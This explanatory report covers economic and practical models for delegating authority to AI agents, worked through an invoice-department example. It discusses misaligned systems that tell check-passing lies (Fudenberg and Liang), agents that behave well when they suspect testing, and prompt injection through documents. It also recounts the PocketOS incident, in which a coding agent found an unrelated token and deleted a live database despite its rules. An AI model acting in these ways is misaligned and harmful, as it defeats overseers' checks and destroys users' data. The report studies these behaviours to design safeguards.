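With an AI agent that works out half of the cases, this gain is 60 dollars. With a better agent that works out 90% of them, it is 28 dollars. Suppose studying a share E of the cases costs her 100 × E² dollars per case, because each further invoice keeps her from more important work. She will study 30% of the cases with the weaker agent and 14% with the better one, or about 8 invoices a day instead of 18. The average result still improves, from 58 to about 76 dollars a case. The manager is behaving sensibly and the firm is better off, but her share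 of the real decisions has fallen by about half, although her formal authority is unchanged.

The model assumes that both sides know α, which is risky because α can change. If the vendor updates the agent and α falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the manager's gain from finding out rises to 64 dollars, and she should study more invoices than ever. But she can notice the change only in the invoices she studies, and by now she studies few.

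Urgency also weakens her power to decide. Suppose a machine has stopped for lack of a part, and the agent proposes a supplier who can fill the gap until the regular delivery arrives. Every hour she spends looking for a better supplier is an hour without the part. If finding the best one would take her about an hour on average and α is 0.8, then by Aghion and Tirole's formula, ignoring interest, she should sign at once if the regular delivery is less than four hours away.

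In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best organisation overloads its managers. Subordinates show more initiative when they know their boss is too busy to interfere much. This benefit disappears when the subordinates are AI agents, so the model does not justify overloading a manager until she can only sign off on their decisions.

Signatures don't show who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule proposals, allowing for subordinates who propose only what they expect to be approved. They also suggest looking at whose favour people seek. In the simplest version of their model, α is the chance that the manager and the agent prefer the same option, so if α is 0.8, the manager would overrule about a fifth of the proposals she has studied. If she overrules one in a hundred, either the agent is better than the firm thought or she isn't studying the proposals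 properly. If suppliers start wording their invoices for the software instead of for her, they have probably noticed that the software is making the decisions.

### Where the model fits an AI agent badly

Accepting a proposal unseen is sensible in the model because even the delegate's favourite option never loses the principal money, but paying a false invoice does. Suppose 19 in 20 of the agent's proposals are worth 80 dollars each and the other one sends 2,000 dollars to a fraudster. The average proposal then loses 24 dollars, so the manager should hold any invoice she has not studied.

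Aghion and Tirole offer a solution in a footnote. If the delegate has hard information, meaning evidence that the principal can verify at once, the principal can demand evidence that rules out the harmful option before she signs. This could be a delivery note from the warehouse or a bank account number that matches the firm's records. The agent's comment that a higher price looks reasonable is soft information, which she cannot verify.

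The model also assumes that a delegate who knows nothing admits it, because a bad project would hurt him too. An AI agent has no such stake and may invent an answer. If it makes a confident proposal for all 60 invoices, including the 6 it has not worked out, the manager no longer knows which ones to hold. Aghion and Tirole also expressly set aside differences in competence.

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

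Many decisions are about an amount, and a principal can ask an adviser to recommend one and then adjust it. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, examines when this is better than letting the adviser decide. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, explain that the principal knows the adviser is biased and corrects for it. The adviser expects this and distorts what he says, so some of his information never reaches her.

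Suppose the right settlement of a disputed invoice lies somewhere between 35,000 and 41,000 dollars, with every amount equally likely. A clerk has read the file and knows the right amount, but he would like to pay 500 dollars more to keep the supplier friendly. The manager can proceed in three ways:

- She lets the clerk settle the dispute, and the firm overpays by 500 dollars each time.
- She decides without him, pays 38,000 dollars and is wrong by 1,500 dollars on average.
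- She asks him for the figure and decides herself. If she subtracts 500 dollars from whatever he says, he will add another 500, and his figures soon mean nothing. He can still credibly tell her whether the amount is low or high. At best, "low" means below 37,000, and she pays 36,000, while "high" means above it, and she pays 39,000. Her average error is then about 833 dollars.

The dividing line is 37,000 dollars because at that point the clerk would like to pay 37,500, halfway between the manager's two payments, so he gains nothing by misreporting on either side of it. In this example, letting him decide is best until his bias reaches 1,500 dollars, the average error of a manager who decides alone. This matches Dessein's general result that a principal should delegate as long as the conflict of aims is small compared with her uncertainty. The economists Foerster and Habermacher describe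 this as a choice between losing information and losing control. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme, because a delegate who expects a veto starts to distort information again.

With an AI agent, the result may reverse. The clerk's advice becomes vague only because he expects the manager to correct it. If the AI purchasing agent proposes 500 dollars too much on every dispute and doesn't react to what the manager does afterwards, she can subtract 500 and pay exactly the right amount. Asking for advice is then better than delegating, and keeping a veto does no harm. The firm can test whether the agent reacts by comparing its proposals with and without a warning that the manager will adjust them.

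The correction works only while the agent's bias is steady and the agent does not learn of the correction. If the firm stores the final payments where the agent can read them, or the vendor trains the next version on them, the agent's proposals may shift. The manager should therefore recalculate the correction from time to time, using disputes in which the right amount has since become clear.

Advice can also amount to delegation when the only choice is yes or no. A manager who knows nothing about an invoice except that the agent recommends paying it, and who finds such recommendations worth following on average, will follow every one, so the outcome is the same as if the agent had decided.

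### When a better AI system makes people work less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with a human employee and an AI system. The AI system takes over the principal's investigation and, with probability E, finds the option that is best for the firm, worth B, at no extra cost. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability e, which depends on her effort. Her favourite option gives her a personal benefit b and gives the firm a share α of B. The firm's best option gives her a share β of b.

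The firm first gives the final decision to either the employee or the AI system. The employee then chooses her effort, the one without the final decision reports what it has found, and the other decides. The firm's payoffs are the two formulas above, with the AI system in the principal's role.

The employee's effort depends on who decides. If the AI system decides, her findings matter only when it has found nothing, so her gain from knowing the facts is (1 − E) × b. If she decides, her findings always matter. But when the AI system has found something, she could have followed its recommendation without them, which is worth β × b to her, so her gain is (1 − β × E) × b. Because β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when the decision is hers. In both cases she works less as the AI system improves.

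In the simplest special case that Athey and colleagues use, b is 1 and her effort equals her gain from knowing the facts. With invented values of 0.8 for α, 0.5 for β and 100 dollars for B, their formulas give these results:

| Reliability of the AI system, E | Her effort if she decides | Her effort if the AI system decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Firm's payoff if the AI system decides |
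|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 84.5 | 90.8 |

The firm should leave the decision with the employee until the AI system's reliability reaches two thirds, and give it to the AI system above that. The firm may also rationally prefer a less reliable system. For example, it is better off with a system that succeeds 20% of the time than with one that succeeds 40%, though having no system is better than either. The AI system adds more than it takes away in lost employee effort only when its reliability is above 75%.

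The result depends on how strongly effort responds. If the employee hardly slackens, or if her aims are so far from the firm's that her effort is worth little, a better system always helps the firm. Athey and colleagues also show that a firm may gain from a biased system. If the system's recommendations are sometimes especially unpleasant for the employee but less harmful to the firm, she works harder to avoid relying on them. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". In the invoice department, such a system might by default send every unclear case to the manager for a long telephone call with the supplier.

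The firm's executives are the principal here, and the finance manager who approves the agent's proposals is the employee. The model predicts that she will look less carefully as the proposals improve, because she expects the agent to catch what she misses, and that the loss will be greatest with a moderately good agent. Hiding each proposal until she has recorded her own view would not be enough, because in the model she chooses her effort before she sees the AI system's report. But unlike the agent, she responds to pay and reputation, so the firm can check her recorded views on invoices whose correct treatment it already knows and reward her for getting them right, which seems better than buying a worse agent.

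Athey and colleagues assume that the employee knows how reliable the AI system is. If she has the final decision and believes that the system succeeds 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, her effort falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and the firm's payoff from 74 to 71. They also assume that an AI system that knows the facts recommends what is best for the firm, which a misaligned system would not do.

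Field data are needed to measure how much less careful reviewers become in practice, and there is little research on who should hold the decision. In the working paper *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on organising work around people and technology and found only 14 with direct evidence on decision authority.

### Control through the choice of options

A manager who studies every proposal may still lose real authority if she sees only the options an AI agent has listed. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers keep the right to sign off. A forecast is one input to a decision, whereas a language model can recommend an action and give plausible reasons for it, which suits a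 manager with little time. This way of gaining authority already appears in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the delegate chooses which of his findings to report.

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 40,000 dollars on an order of 35,000. The agent offers the manager two options: pay in full and keep the supplier, or reject the invoice and risk a production stop. She pays in full, but she would have paid 35,000 dollars and disputed the rest if the agent had listed that option. The omission cost the firm 5,000 dollars, although the manager signed the payment. The agent's wording can also influence her choice, for example if its summary describes the extra 5,000 dollars as an adjustment for higher steel prices rather than a 14% overcharge.

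In this case, an experienced manager would probably notice the gap, because disputing part of an invoice is a standard response. Park's argument is stronger where the options come from a search. If the agent compares 40 replacement suppliers and shows her 3, she cannot ask about a supplier she has never heard of.

Park adds that the firm doesn't fully control how the agent ranks the options either, because the ranking reflects values the vendor set in training. Park tested four language models: small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of Meta's open Llama models before and after training meant to instil such values.

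Each model faced 20 business dilemmas with two defensible options, one of which matched the values that vendors aim for. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must choose between monitoring it and halting production. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers for each combination of dilemma and pressure. The comparison covers only the dilemmas where a model had chosen the value-consistent option at least half the time without pressure. Llama switched its majority answer in 20 of 30 combinations without the additional training and in 5 of 57 with it. The OpenAI model switched in 15 of 60 and the Anthropic model in 1 of 60. In a separate ranking task, the training reduced the share of answers in which Llama put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share in which it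 put customers first from 8% to 42%.

These results are good evidence that training sets a model's default priorities. They do not show that an AI system gains real authority over managers, because no managers took part. Park also concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiments cannot establish this because they used deliberately simple prompts. Besides, many firms would want a system that still recommends halting a contaminated production line after someone mentions shareholder returns.

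The finance manager can run a similar test on her agent. She gives it the same disputed invoice twice, once with an instruction to protect cash and once with an instruction to protect the relationship with the supplier, and checks whether its ranking changes. If it doesn't, she should treat the ranking as the vendor's default and make her own.

The firm can also limit the agent's control over which options the manager sees. For disputed invoices, it can require the agent to list the same options every time, including partial payment, and fill in the cost of each. A fixed list is not possible when the agent searches for suppliers, but the agent can list the suppliers it excluded, with the reason for each. The manager can then check the reasons for one or two of them herself.

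## Limits on what an AI agent may see and do

The models of authority above assume that the principal knows how far the delegate's aims differ from her own. A firm that buys an AI agent often doesn't know this, and a misaligned agent may behave well until it has more freedom. But the firm chooses the agent's scope, meaning the data it may see and the actions it may take. A well-chosen scope limits the harm the agent can do even if the firm has guessed wrong about its aims, whether or not a manager keeps the formal authority to sign.

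### An AI system with unknown aims

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much information to give an AI system that may be aligned or misaligned. In their example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, but not for which ones. A treatment that works is worth 1, one that fails is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without more information, the hospital treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0, because the treatment would fail more often than it worked.

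The hospital can give the AI system one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. The hospital doesn't know how this fact relates to the need for treatment. The AI system has this information and reports what share of each group needs treatment. The hospital then treats every group whose reported share is at least half.

An aligned system reports the truth. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. The hospital then treats only the 40% of patients who need it, and its payoff is 0.4.

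A misaligned system in this model aims to minimise the hospital's payoff. It can lie, but the hospital checks its report against data showing that 40% of patients need treatment, so a claim that everyone needs treatment would be caught. The system can pass the check by reporting that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The larger group is 60% of patients, so the reported total is still 40%. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and its payoff is −0.6.

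If full information and no information are the only options, a hospital that puts a weight w on the aligned case should compare 0 with

0.4 × w − 0.6 × (1 − w)

This is positive when w is above 0.6, so if w is a probability, the hospital must be more than 60% confident that the system is aligned. Both payoffs are extremes because they assume that the new fact perfectly predicts the need for treatment. The worst case also assumes that the system uses everything it knows to do harm. An AI purchasing agent that approves invoices too readily because of a bad closing target would do less damage, so −0.6 is a limit on the loss rather than a forecast.

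### Letting the system influence a few cases

The hospital can choose an option between full information and none, a fact that separates slightly less than 20% of patients from the rest. Even if the larger group included every patient who needs treatment, they would make up less than half of it, so no report that passes the check can persuade the hospital to treat that group. The AI system can therefore influence only the small group, where its help adds almost 0.2 at best and its sabotage subtracts almost 0.2 at worst. If the small group grows to exactly 20%, half of the larger group could need treatment, so the lie about that group becomes believable again and the worst case drops to −0.4.

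With this third option, the hospital should give the system the 40/60 fact if the weight on the aligned case is above two thirds, the restricted fact if it is between one half and two thirds, and nothing if it is below one half. Some use of the system is therefore worthwhile at a confidence below 0.6, but full use requires more than 0.6.

The balance between harm and benefit depends on how much the hospital already knows. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the system can never persuade the hospital to treat the majority. The hospital can then limit the harm as much as it likes by shrinking the small group. If 25% need treatment and the new fact separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the system can cause at most 1% to be wrongly treated. Where the need is close to even, a small lie is enough to change the decision. In another example from Fudenberg and Liang, a cautious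 hospital can let the system influence 30% of the patients in a subgroup where 65% need treatment, but only 4% in a subgroup where 52% do.

The same reasoning applies to invoices. Suppose the firm's records show that 24 of the 60 doubtful invoices a day (40%) turn out to be justified. Paying a justified invoice at once gains the firm 100 dollars, for example through a discount for early payment. Paying an unjustified one loses 100 dollars, and holding an invoice gains and loses nothing. If the manager follows the AI purchasing agent's report on all 60, the firm gains 2,400 dollars a day at best. At worst, it pays only the 36 unjustified invoices and loses 3,600 dollars.

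Now she lets the agent single out only one small group in its report, the 11 invoices from suppliers whose contracts link prices to the cost of steel. The other 49 form a single block. At most 24 of the 49 can be justified, which is less than half, so she keeps the whole block on hold whatever the agent reports. The most the agent can now gain or lose for the firm is 1,100 dollars a day. If the small group had a twelfth invoice, the block would shrink to 48. Then 24 would be half the block, and a false report about it could succeed.

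In a real department the agent would probably release payments itself instead of reporting percentages. The equivalent limit is permission to release payments for only those 11 invoices. For this to work, the firm needs to know the past rate of justified invoices and the size of the group, both of which it can count. It doesn't need to understand how the agent reaches its conclusions.

Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose how informative the new facts can be. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is neither very trusting nor very suspicious, the best facts identify some patients who definitely need treatment and don't distinguish among the rest. For invoices, a signed letter in which the firm accepted a price increase is such a fact. The extra charge is due if the letter exists, and otherwise the invoice stays on hold, whatever the agent thinks of the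 supplier.

Testing is another way to deal with unknown aims. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes that the principal can neither restrict the AI system's options nor punish it. She can, however, commit in advance to a testing scheme, simulate the task as a test, and keep the system from remembering enough to tell a test from real work. A misaligned system then risks exposure each time it misbehaves, so tests catch some of these systems and the risk of a test makes others behave well in real work. With enough tests, the principal can do both as effectively as she likes. Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) quotes two further results: tests still screen out misaligned systems if she cannot commit or if the system gets partial clues about whether the task is real, but without commitment they help only if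 its recall is imperfect. The theory requires a convincing simulation and a system that takes the risk of exposure into account. In the invoice department, the firm would have to clear the agent's memory between invoices and invent suppliers that look real.

### One kind of decision or every kind

A limit on losses doesn't show whether delegation is worthwhile. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh three properties of a delegate: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

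Researchers have found that a principal should let an AI agent make every possible decision only under extreme conditions. Even if the principal and the agent share the same values, she must trust its judgement completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she must expect the same. If their values may differ, she must also agree with its ranking of any two options once she knows what it believes and wants. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The agent could face a choice between any two options, so if she disagreed with it about even one pair, it would choose wrongly in her view when faced with those two.

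Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. Even an AI purchasing agent biased towards closing cases quickly can handle the 940 routine invoices a day, because the quick decision is almost always right for them.

Greater reach can also make up for misalignment. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each may open boxes with uncertain contents or leave them shut. Alice has access to three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, another is worth 0, and she leaves the third shut because it would lose money. Bob has access to the same three and to two better ones, worth 2.5 and 5. The average box earns Alice 0.67 and Bob 1.90. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that subtracts the gains from right decisions from the losses from wrong ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Alice would still benefit from delegating to Bob if he kept 1 for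 himself each time.

Giving a delegate a wider range of options can also make delegation worse, because a delegate with worse options than the principal has can do more damage. An AI purchasing agent that searches 40 suppliers may find better prices than the manager would, but letting it change bank details as well adds a way to cause harm and no benefit.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, but concede that AI systems based on neural networks rarely fit this description. Their negative result probably still holds, since universal delegation to an opaque and inconsistent system should be harder to justify. The positive result depends on estimates of how the agent behaves in the chosen context, and a firm has to collect these itself. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn how the agent behaves by delegating repeatedly and watching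 the results, but that this works less well as the stakes rise.

### Permissions and mandates

A firm uses permissions to limit what an AI agent can see and do. Many firms write these limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never change a supplier's bank details". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that such written limits are convenient but not reliable enough on their own. Phrases like "sensitive data" are vague, and an attacker may insert conflicting instructions into a document the agent reads. The language model would also have to enforce the limits on itself.

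South and colleagues recommend formal rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as a folder, a database or a payment service. Resource limits are the better foundation because a firm can list its resources. If someone tricks the agent, it still cannot open resources that the system blocks. But formal rules grow long, need rewriting for each new system, and suit open-ended tasks poorly. South and colleagues propose that a person write the limits in plain language, that a language model translate them into formal rules, and that the person check the translation before it takes effect. They leave the reliability of the translation to later work.

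Outside parties also need to know what the firm has allowed. When an AI agent logs in to a supplier's website with the manager's password, the supplier cannot tell that it is dealing with software, or whether the software may place orders. South and colleagues propose extending two internet standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 already lets an online calendar read a traveller's bookings from an airline without knowing the traveller's airline password. OpenID Connect adds proof of the user's identity. Under the proposal, a service would receive one digital record identifying the user, another identifying the agent, and a delegation token linking the two. The user signs the token, which sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends and how a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

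An expiry date on an AI agent's access protects the firm if people forget to revoke it. If the firm opens a supplier's ordering system to the purchasing agent in March for a single order, the access should end when the order arrives. Without an expiry date, it may still be open in October, when nobody remembers granting it.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do on the principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it. Revoking it does not necessarily switch off the agent, because a customer may hold the mandate while a vendor runs the software. If the customer ends the contract, the agent loses its authority to act for the customer but may keep running on the vendor's servers. The customer should therefore also cancel the agent's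 passwords and tokens.

Under Ferreira's rule for chains of delegation, authority can shrink from one link to the next but never grow. Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent read all supplier contracts and release payments of up to 5,000 dollars. If the agent starts a second agent to compare steel prices, it can let the second agent read the steel contracts without giving it the right to pay, but it cannot give the second agent a payment limit of 10,000 dollars. When several parties set hard limits, an agent may do only what all of them permit, so if the bank caps the purchasing agent's payments at 3,000 dollars, neither agent can exceed that.

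Ferreira also forbids an agent to widen its own authority through learning. If the manager approves 20 exceptions in a row, the agent may get better at preparing such cases, but it still has no permission to approve the twenty-first. The framework is purely theoretical, and its rules protect the firm only as far as the payment system enforces them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting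 a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent deleted the volume with a single command in nine seconds, which erased both the live database and the backups that Railway kept there.

At the time, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

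The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and he published the text as a confession. The text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards. It does show that the rules were available to the agent and did not stop it. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and the case supports him.

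Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that they could not restrict a token to one operation or one environment. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, for example for a single project. He admits that the choice was not obvious and that the easiest route gave access to the whole account. Either way, PocketOS meant to delegate only decisions about web domains, but the token delegated nearly every kind of decision, including the deletion of any database.

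The agent's permission to read files mattered as much as the token's powers. Nobody gave the agent the token, but it could read the file that contained it, and anyone who holds this kind of token can use it. What an agent may see therefore partly determines what it can do. Ferreira's rule covers only the authority that a delegator passes on deliberately, so an agent can escape it by finding someone else's credential. The invoice department would have the same problem if the purchasing agent could search old emails and one of them contained the login for the firm's bank.

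### Limits graded by reversibility

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented most of the damage. When a person deleted a volume on its website, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion so that the person could undo it, but it deleted the volume at once if a program sent the same command directly. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now applies the delay to both routes. Whether an act is reversible depends partly on the system around it, so a firm can often make an act reversible instead of forbidding it.

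Reversibility is a useful criterion because it requires no knowledge of the agent's aims. If the firm can undo an act, the damage is limited whether the agent is misaligned or merely careless, and the firm learns something about the agent. Ferreira includes irreversibility in an act's "footprint", along with the changes the act makes, the resources it uses and the burden it leaves behind. Among the acts that do the job adequately, the agent should choose the one with the smallest footprint. At PocketOS, asking Crane for the right login details would have met that test.

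Prisma's *AGENTS.md for databases*, a set of instructions from a database software company, sets a similar limit. An agent may not empty or delete a database without a person's explicit confirmation, unless the database is a throwaway one that exists only for the current task. Since August 2025, Prisma's software has also detected when a popular AI agent is running it and enforced a version of this rule.

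The invoice department could grade its agent's permissions in the same way:

| Act | Can the firm undo it? | Limit on the AI purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put an invoice on hold | Yes, at once | Acts alone |
| Schedule a payment | Yes, until the payment run | Acts alone, with a 48-hour delay |
| Send a payment | Partly, and at a cost | Only if order and delivery note match |
| Email a supplier | No | Only from standard texts |
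| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | No access |
| Delete payment records | Only from a separate backup | No access |

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. A wrong payment is harder to notice. Suppose the agent schedules ten wrong payments a day, each of 200 dollars, and the warehouse reports missing goods within two days for six of them. A 48-hour delay would save 1,200 dollars a day, and the other 800 would be paid out. A longer delay would catch more mistakes, but the firm would lose more discounts for early payment.

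Permission to read carries risk even though reading changes nothing, because a firm cannot recall information once it has leaked. An agent poses little danger to suppliers if it can read their bank details but cannot send messages, or if it can send messages but has read nothing confidential. An agent with both permissions can leak the details. The firm should therefore assess the risk of combinations of permissions as well as of each permission separately.

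### What narrow limits cost

Every limit that blocks a harmful act can block a useful one too. In the hospital example, restricting the AI system to a fifth of the patients halves the best result from 0.4 to 0.2, and shutting it out gives up the whole 0.4. In the invoice department, the cost depends on how likely the firm thinks it is that the agent is aligned. The table shows the average gain per day in dollars, using the best and worst cases from above:

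| Probability that the agent is aligned | Influence on all 60 invoices | Influence on 11 invoices | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 880 | 0 |
| 70% | 600 | 440 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| 40% | −1,200 | −220 | 0 |

The narrow scope earns money at 60% and the wide one does not, but at 90% the narrow scope costs the firm 920 dollars a day. The two are equally good at about 66%. A firm should therefore review a narrow scope when tests or experience give it more confidence in the agent, or it will keep losing money to limits it no longer needs. A firm can rely on these averages if it can absorb the worst case. A small company that could lose its only customer database should accept a lower average to avoid that loss.

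Ferreira treats an overly narrow permission as a loss to the principal, just like bad work done within the permission. Firms seldom record this loss because an unclaimed discount attracts less attention than a deleted database. The invoice department could estimate it by letting the agent recommend a decision on every invoice, including those it is not allowed to handle, and later counting how many of its recommendations on those invoices were right.

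Restricting data also causes mistakes. If a director agrees to a higher price by email and the agent cannot read the email, it will hold back payment on a correct invoice. Giving the agent access to the directors' emails would solve this but expose everything else in them. Directors could instead file agreed price changes in a shared folder that the agent can read.

Limiting the agent leaves more work for people. The agent can influence only 11 of the 60 doubtful invoices, so the other 49 go to the finance manager or stay on hold. Reviewing all 49 at 6 minutes each would take her almost five hours a day. South and colleagues warn that users who receive too many requests for approval start to grant them without reading. If she approves the agent's suggestions unread, the firm again faces the risk of the wide scope, but with her signature on every payment.

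## Differences in speed and the limits of human review

When a firm limits what an AI agent may do, the cases outside those limits go to people, who work at the same pace however fast the cases arrive. The span of supervision is the amount of delegated work one supervisor can check properly. In the invoice department, the finance manager can check 80 invoices a day, at 6 minutes each. The AI purchasing agent handles 1,000 a day and could handle 10,000 if the firm paid for more computing. According to Reid and colleagues, one way systems of several AI agents fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

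### Routine cases below, exceptions above

Organisations have always had to ration their experts' time. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains hierarchy as a response to this problem. Because it is costly to match each problem with someone who knows how to solve it, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rarer or harder ones up to specialists.

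Suppose one invoice in 200 involves customs duty, and ten clerks process 100 invoices each a day. Each clerk meets such a case every second day, so training all ten is hardly worthwhile. A single specialist who receives all these cases sees five a day and soon learns the rules well. Nobody has to sort the invoices beforehand, because a clerk who cannot solve one passes it to the specialist.

How much work one specialist can support depends on how much of it reaches her:

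cases supported per day = reviews per day ÷ share of cases passed up

In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later research that applies this idea to wages, firm growth and offshoring. They report that the early empirical studies have confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That evidence comes from hierarchies of people, and AI agents differ from human subordinates in two ways that matter here.

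Training ten clerks costs ten times as much as training one, but a firm that writes a customs rule for one copy of an AI agent can give the same rule to every copy. The cost of training is therefore a weaker reason to limit the agent to common cases. The firm will refer cases to a higher level mainly because the agent is unreliable on them, lacks the facts or isn't authorised to decide them.

A clerk who does not understand a customs form usually notices and asks, but an AI agent may misjudge its own confidence and process the form wrongly instead of escalating it to a person. The manager then spends her time on the exceptions the agent recognised and never sees the ones it missed.

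Some systems already arrange AI agents in this kind of hierarchy. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a task starts at the lowest tier that could plausibly handle it, and the tier above reviews the result. If the result fails, the lower tier tries again with the reviewer's feedback. After a second failure, the task moves up one tier, and the highest tier is the human principal. The system stores the principal's answers as "standing decisions" and reads them each time it starts, so it can keep working while she is away.

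Standing decisions turn exceptions into routine cases. If 15 of the finance manager's 80 cases in a day concern the same new fuel surcharge, one decision settles them all, along with any that arrive tomorrow. But standing decisions do not help catch errors that pass review. In this design, the directing agent reads at most forty lines of any log and relies on summaries for the rest, so a fault missing from the summary will not reach the next tier.

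### Eighty reviews a day

With 80 reviews a day, the manager can support 1,000 invoices only if the agent escalates at most 8% of them. If the volume grows to 10,000, the firm can do one of the following:

- It can cut the share of escalated invoices to 0.8%.
- It can keep the share at 8%, which means 800 reviews a day, and hire nine more reviewers. At 60 dollars an hour they cost 4,320 dollars a day.
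- It can keep both the share and the single manager, who then has 36 seconds for each review.

A share of 0.8% depends partly on the suppliers as well as on the software. If 6% of invoices are doubtful, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 invoices include 600 doubtful ones. The manager sees 80 of them and the agent decides the other 520. That is acceptable if the agent has become good enough to decide them, but the firm would need to know this before it lowers the share, because nobody would be checking those 520 decisions for errors.

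A manager who glances at all 800 escalated invoices for 36 seconds each can find more errors than one who studies only 80 of them. If a careful review catches 80% of errors, and the 80 invoices have the same error rate as the full 800, the glance has to catch only more than 8% of errors to find more in total. But the errors that show up in 36 seconds, such as a wrong total or a repeated invoice number, are ones that software finds at lower cost. The remaining errors require a person to check a contract clause or call the warehouse, and a glance catches almost none of them.

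The limit of 8% is also too generous, because escalations don't arrive evenly. If each of the 1,000 invoices has an independent 8% chance of escalation, about one day in six brings 89 or more. The manager can't use a quiet day to review invoices that haven't arrived yet, so a backlog builds even though the average matches her capacity. The firm should plan for a lower share and decide in advance what happens to an invoice that nobody has reviewed in time. If the system pays it by default, escalation only delays the payment.

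### When a review pays

Capacity sets how many invoices the manager can review. Whether she should review a particular one depends on four quantities. A review pays when

chance of an error × loss from the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

A review costs the firm 6 dollars of the manager's time. If 1% of invoices contain an error and she catches 80% of those errors, a review prevents 0.8% of the possible loss on average. It is worth doing only if an undetected error would cost the firm more than 750 dollars. If she catches only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 1,200 dollars.

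| Chance of an error | Threshold if she catches 80% | Threshold if she catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7,500 | $12,000 |
| 1% | $750 | $1,200 |
| 10% | $75 | $120 |

The loss in this rule is the amount the firm would fail to recover, not the amount on the invoice. If the supplier reliably returns a 1,000-dollar overpayment, the firm loses only the 50 dollars of staff time spent reclaiming it, so reversible acts seldom justify a review beforehand. Delay adds to the cost of a review. If an invoice loses a 10-dollar discount while it waits for the manager, the review costs 16 dollars and the threshold in the middle row becomes 2,000 dollars.

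The firm can use the rule to decide which invoices to review and how many reviewers it needs. If more than 80 invoices a day pass the test, the manager should choose those with the largest expected savings. The firm should hire a second reviewer if reviewing the remaining invoices would save more than the reviewer costs.

The reviewer's chance of catching an error is the easiest of the four quantities to overestimate. A firm can measure it the same way it tests the agent, by mixing cases with known answers into the daily work. How carefully she checks will depend on how much time she has and, as a later section explains, on what she believes about who produced the work.

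If the second AI agent reviews an invoice for 5 cents and catches half the errors, its review is worth the cost whenever the possible loss exceeds 10 dollars, which is true of nearly every invoice. The chance of an error then falls from 1% to 0.5% before the invoice reaches the manager, and the possible loss that justifies her review doubles to 1,500 dollars. This assumes that she is as good at catching the remaining errors, and that the two AI agents don't tend to miss the same ones. Under those assumptions, a firm that adds automatic review should reduce human review, so a fall in human review is not in itself a sign of neglect.

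### A company that set out to double its output

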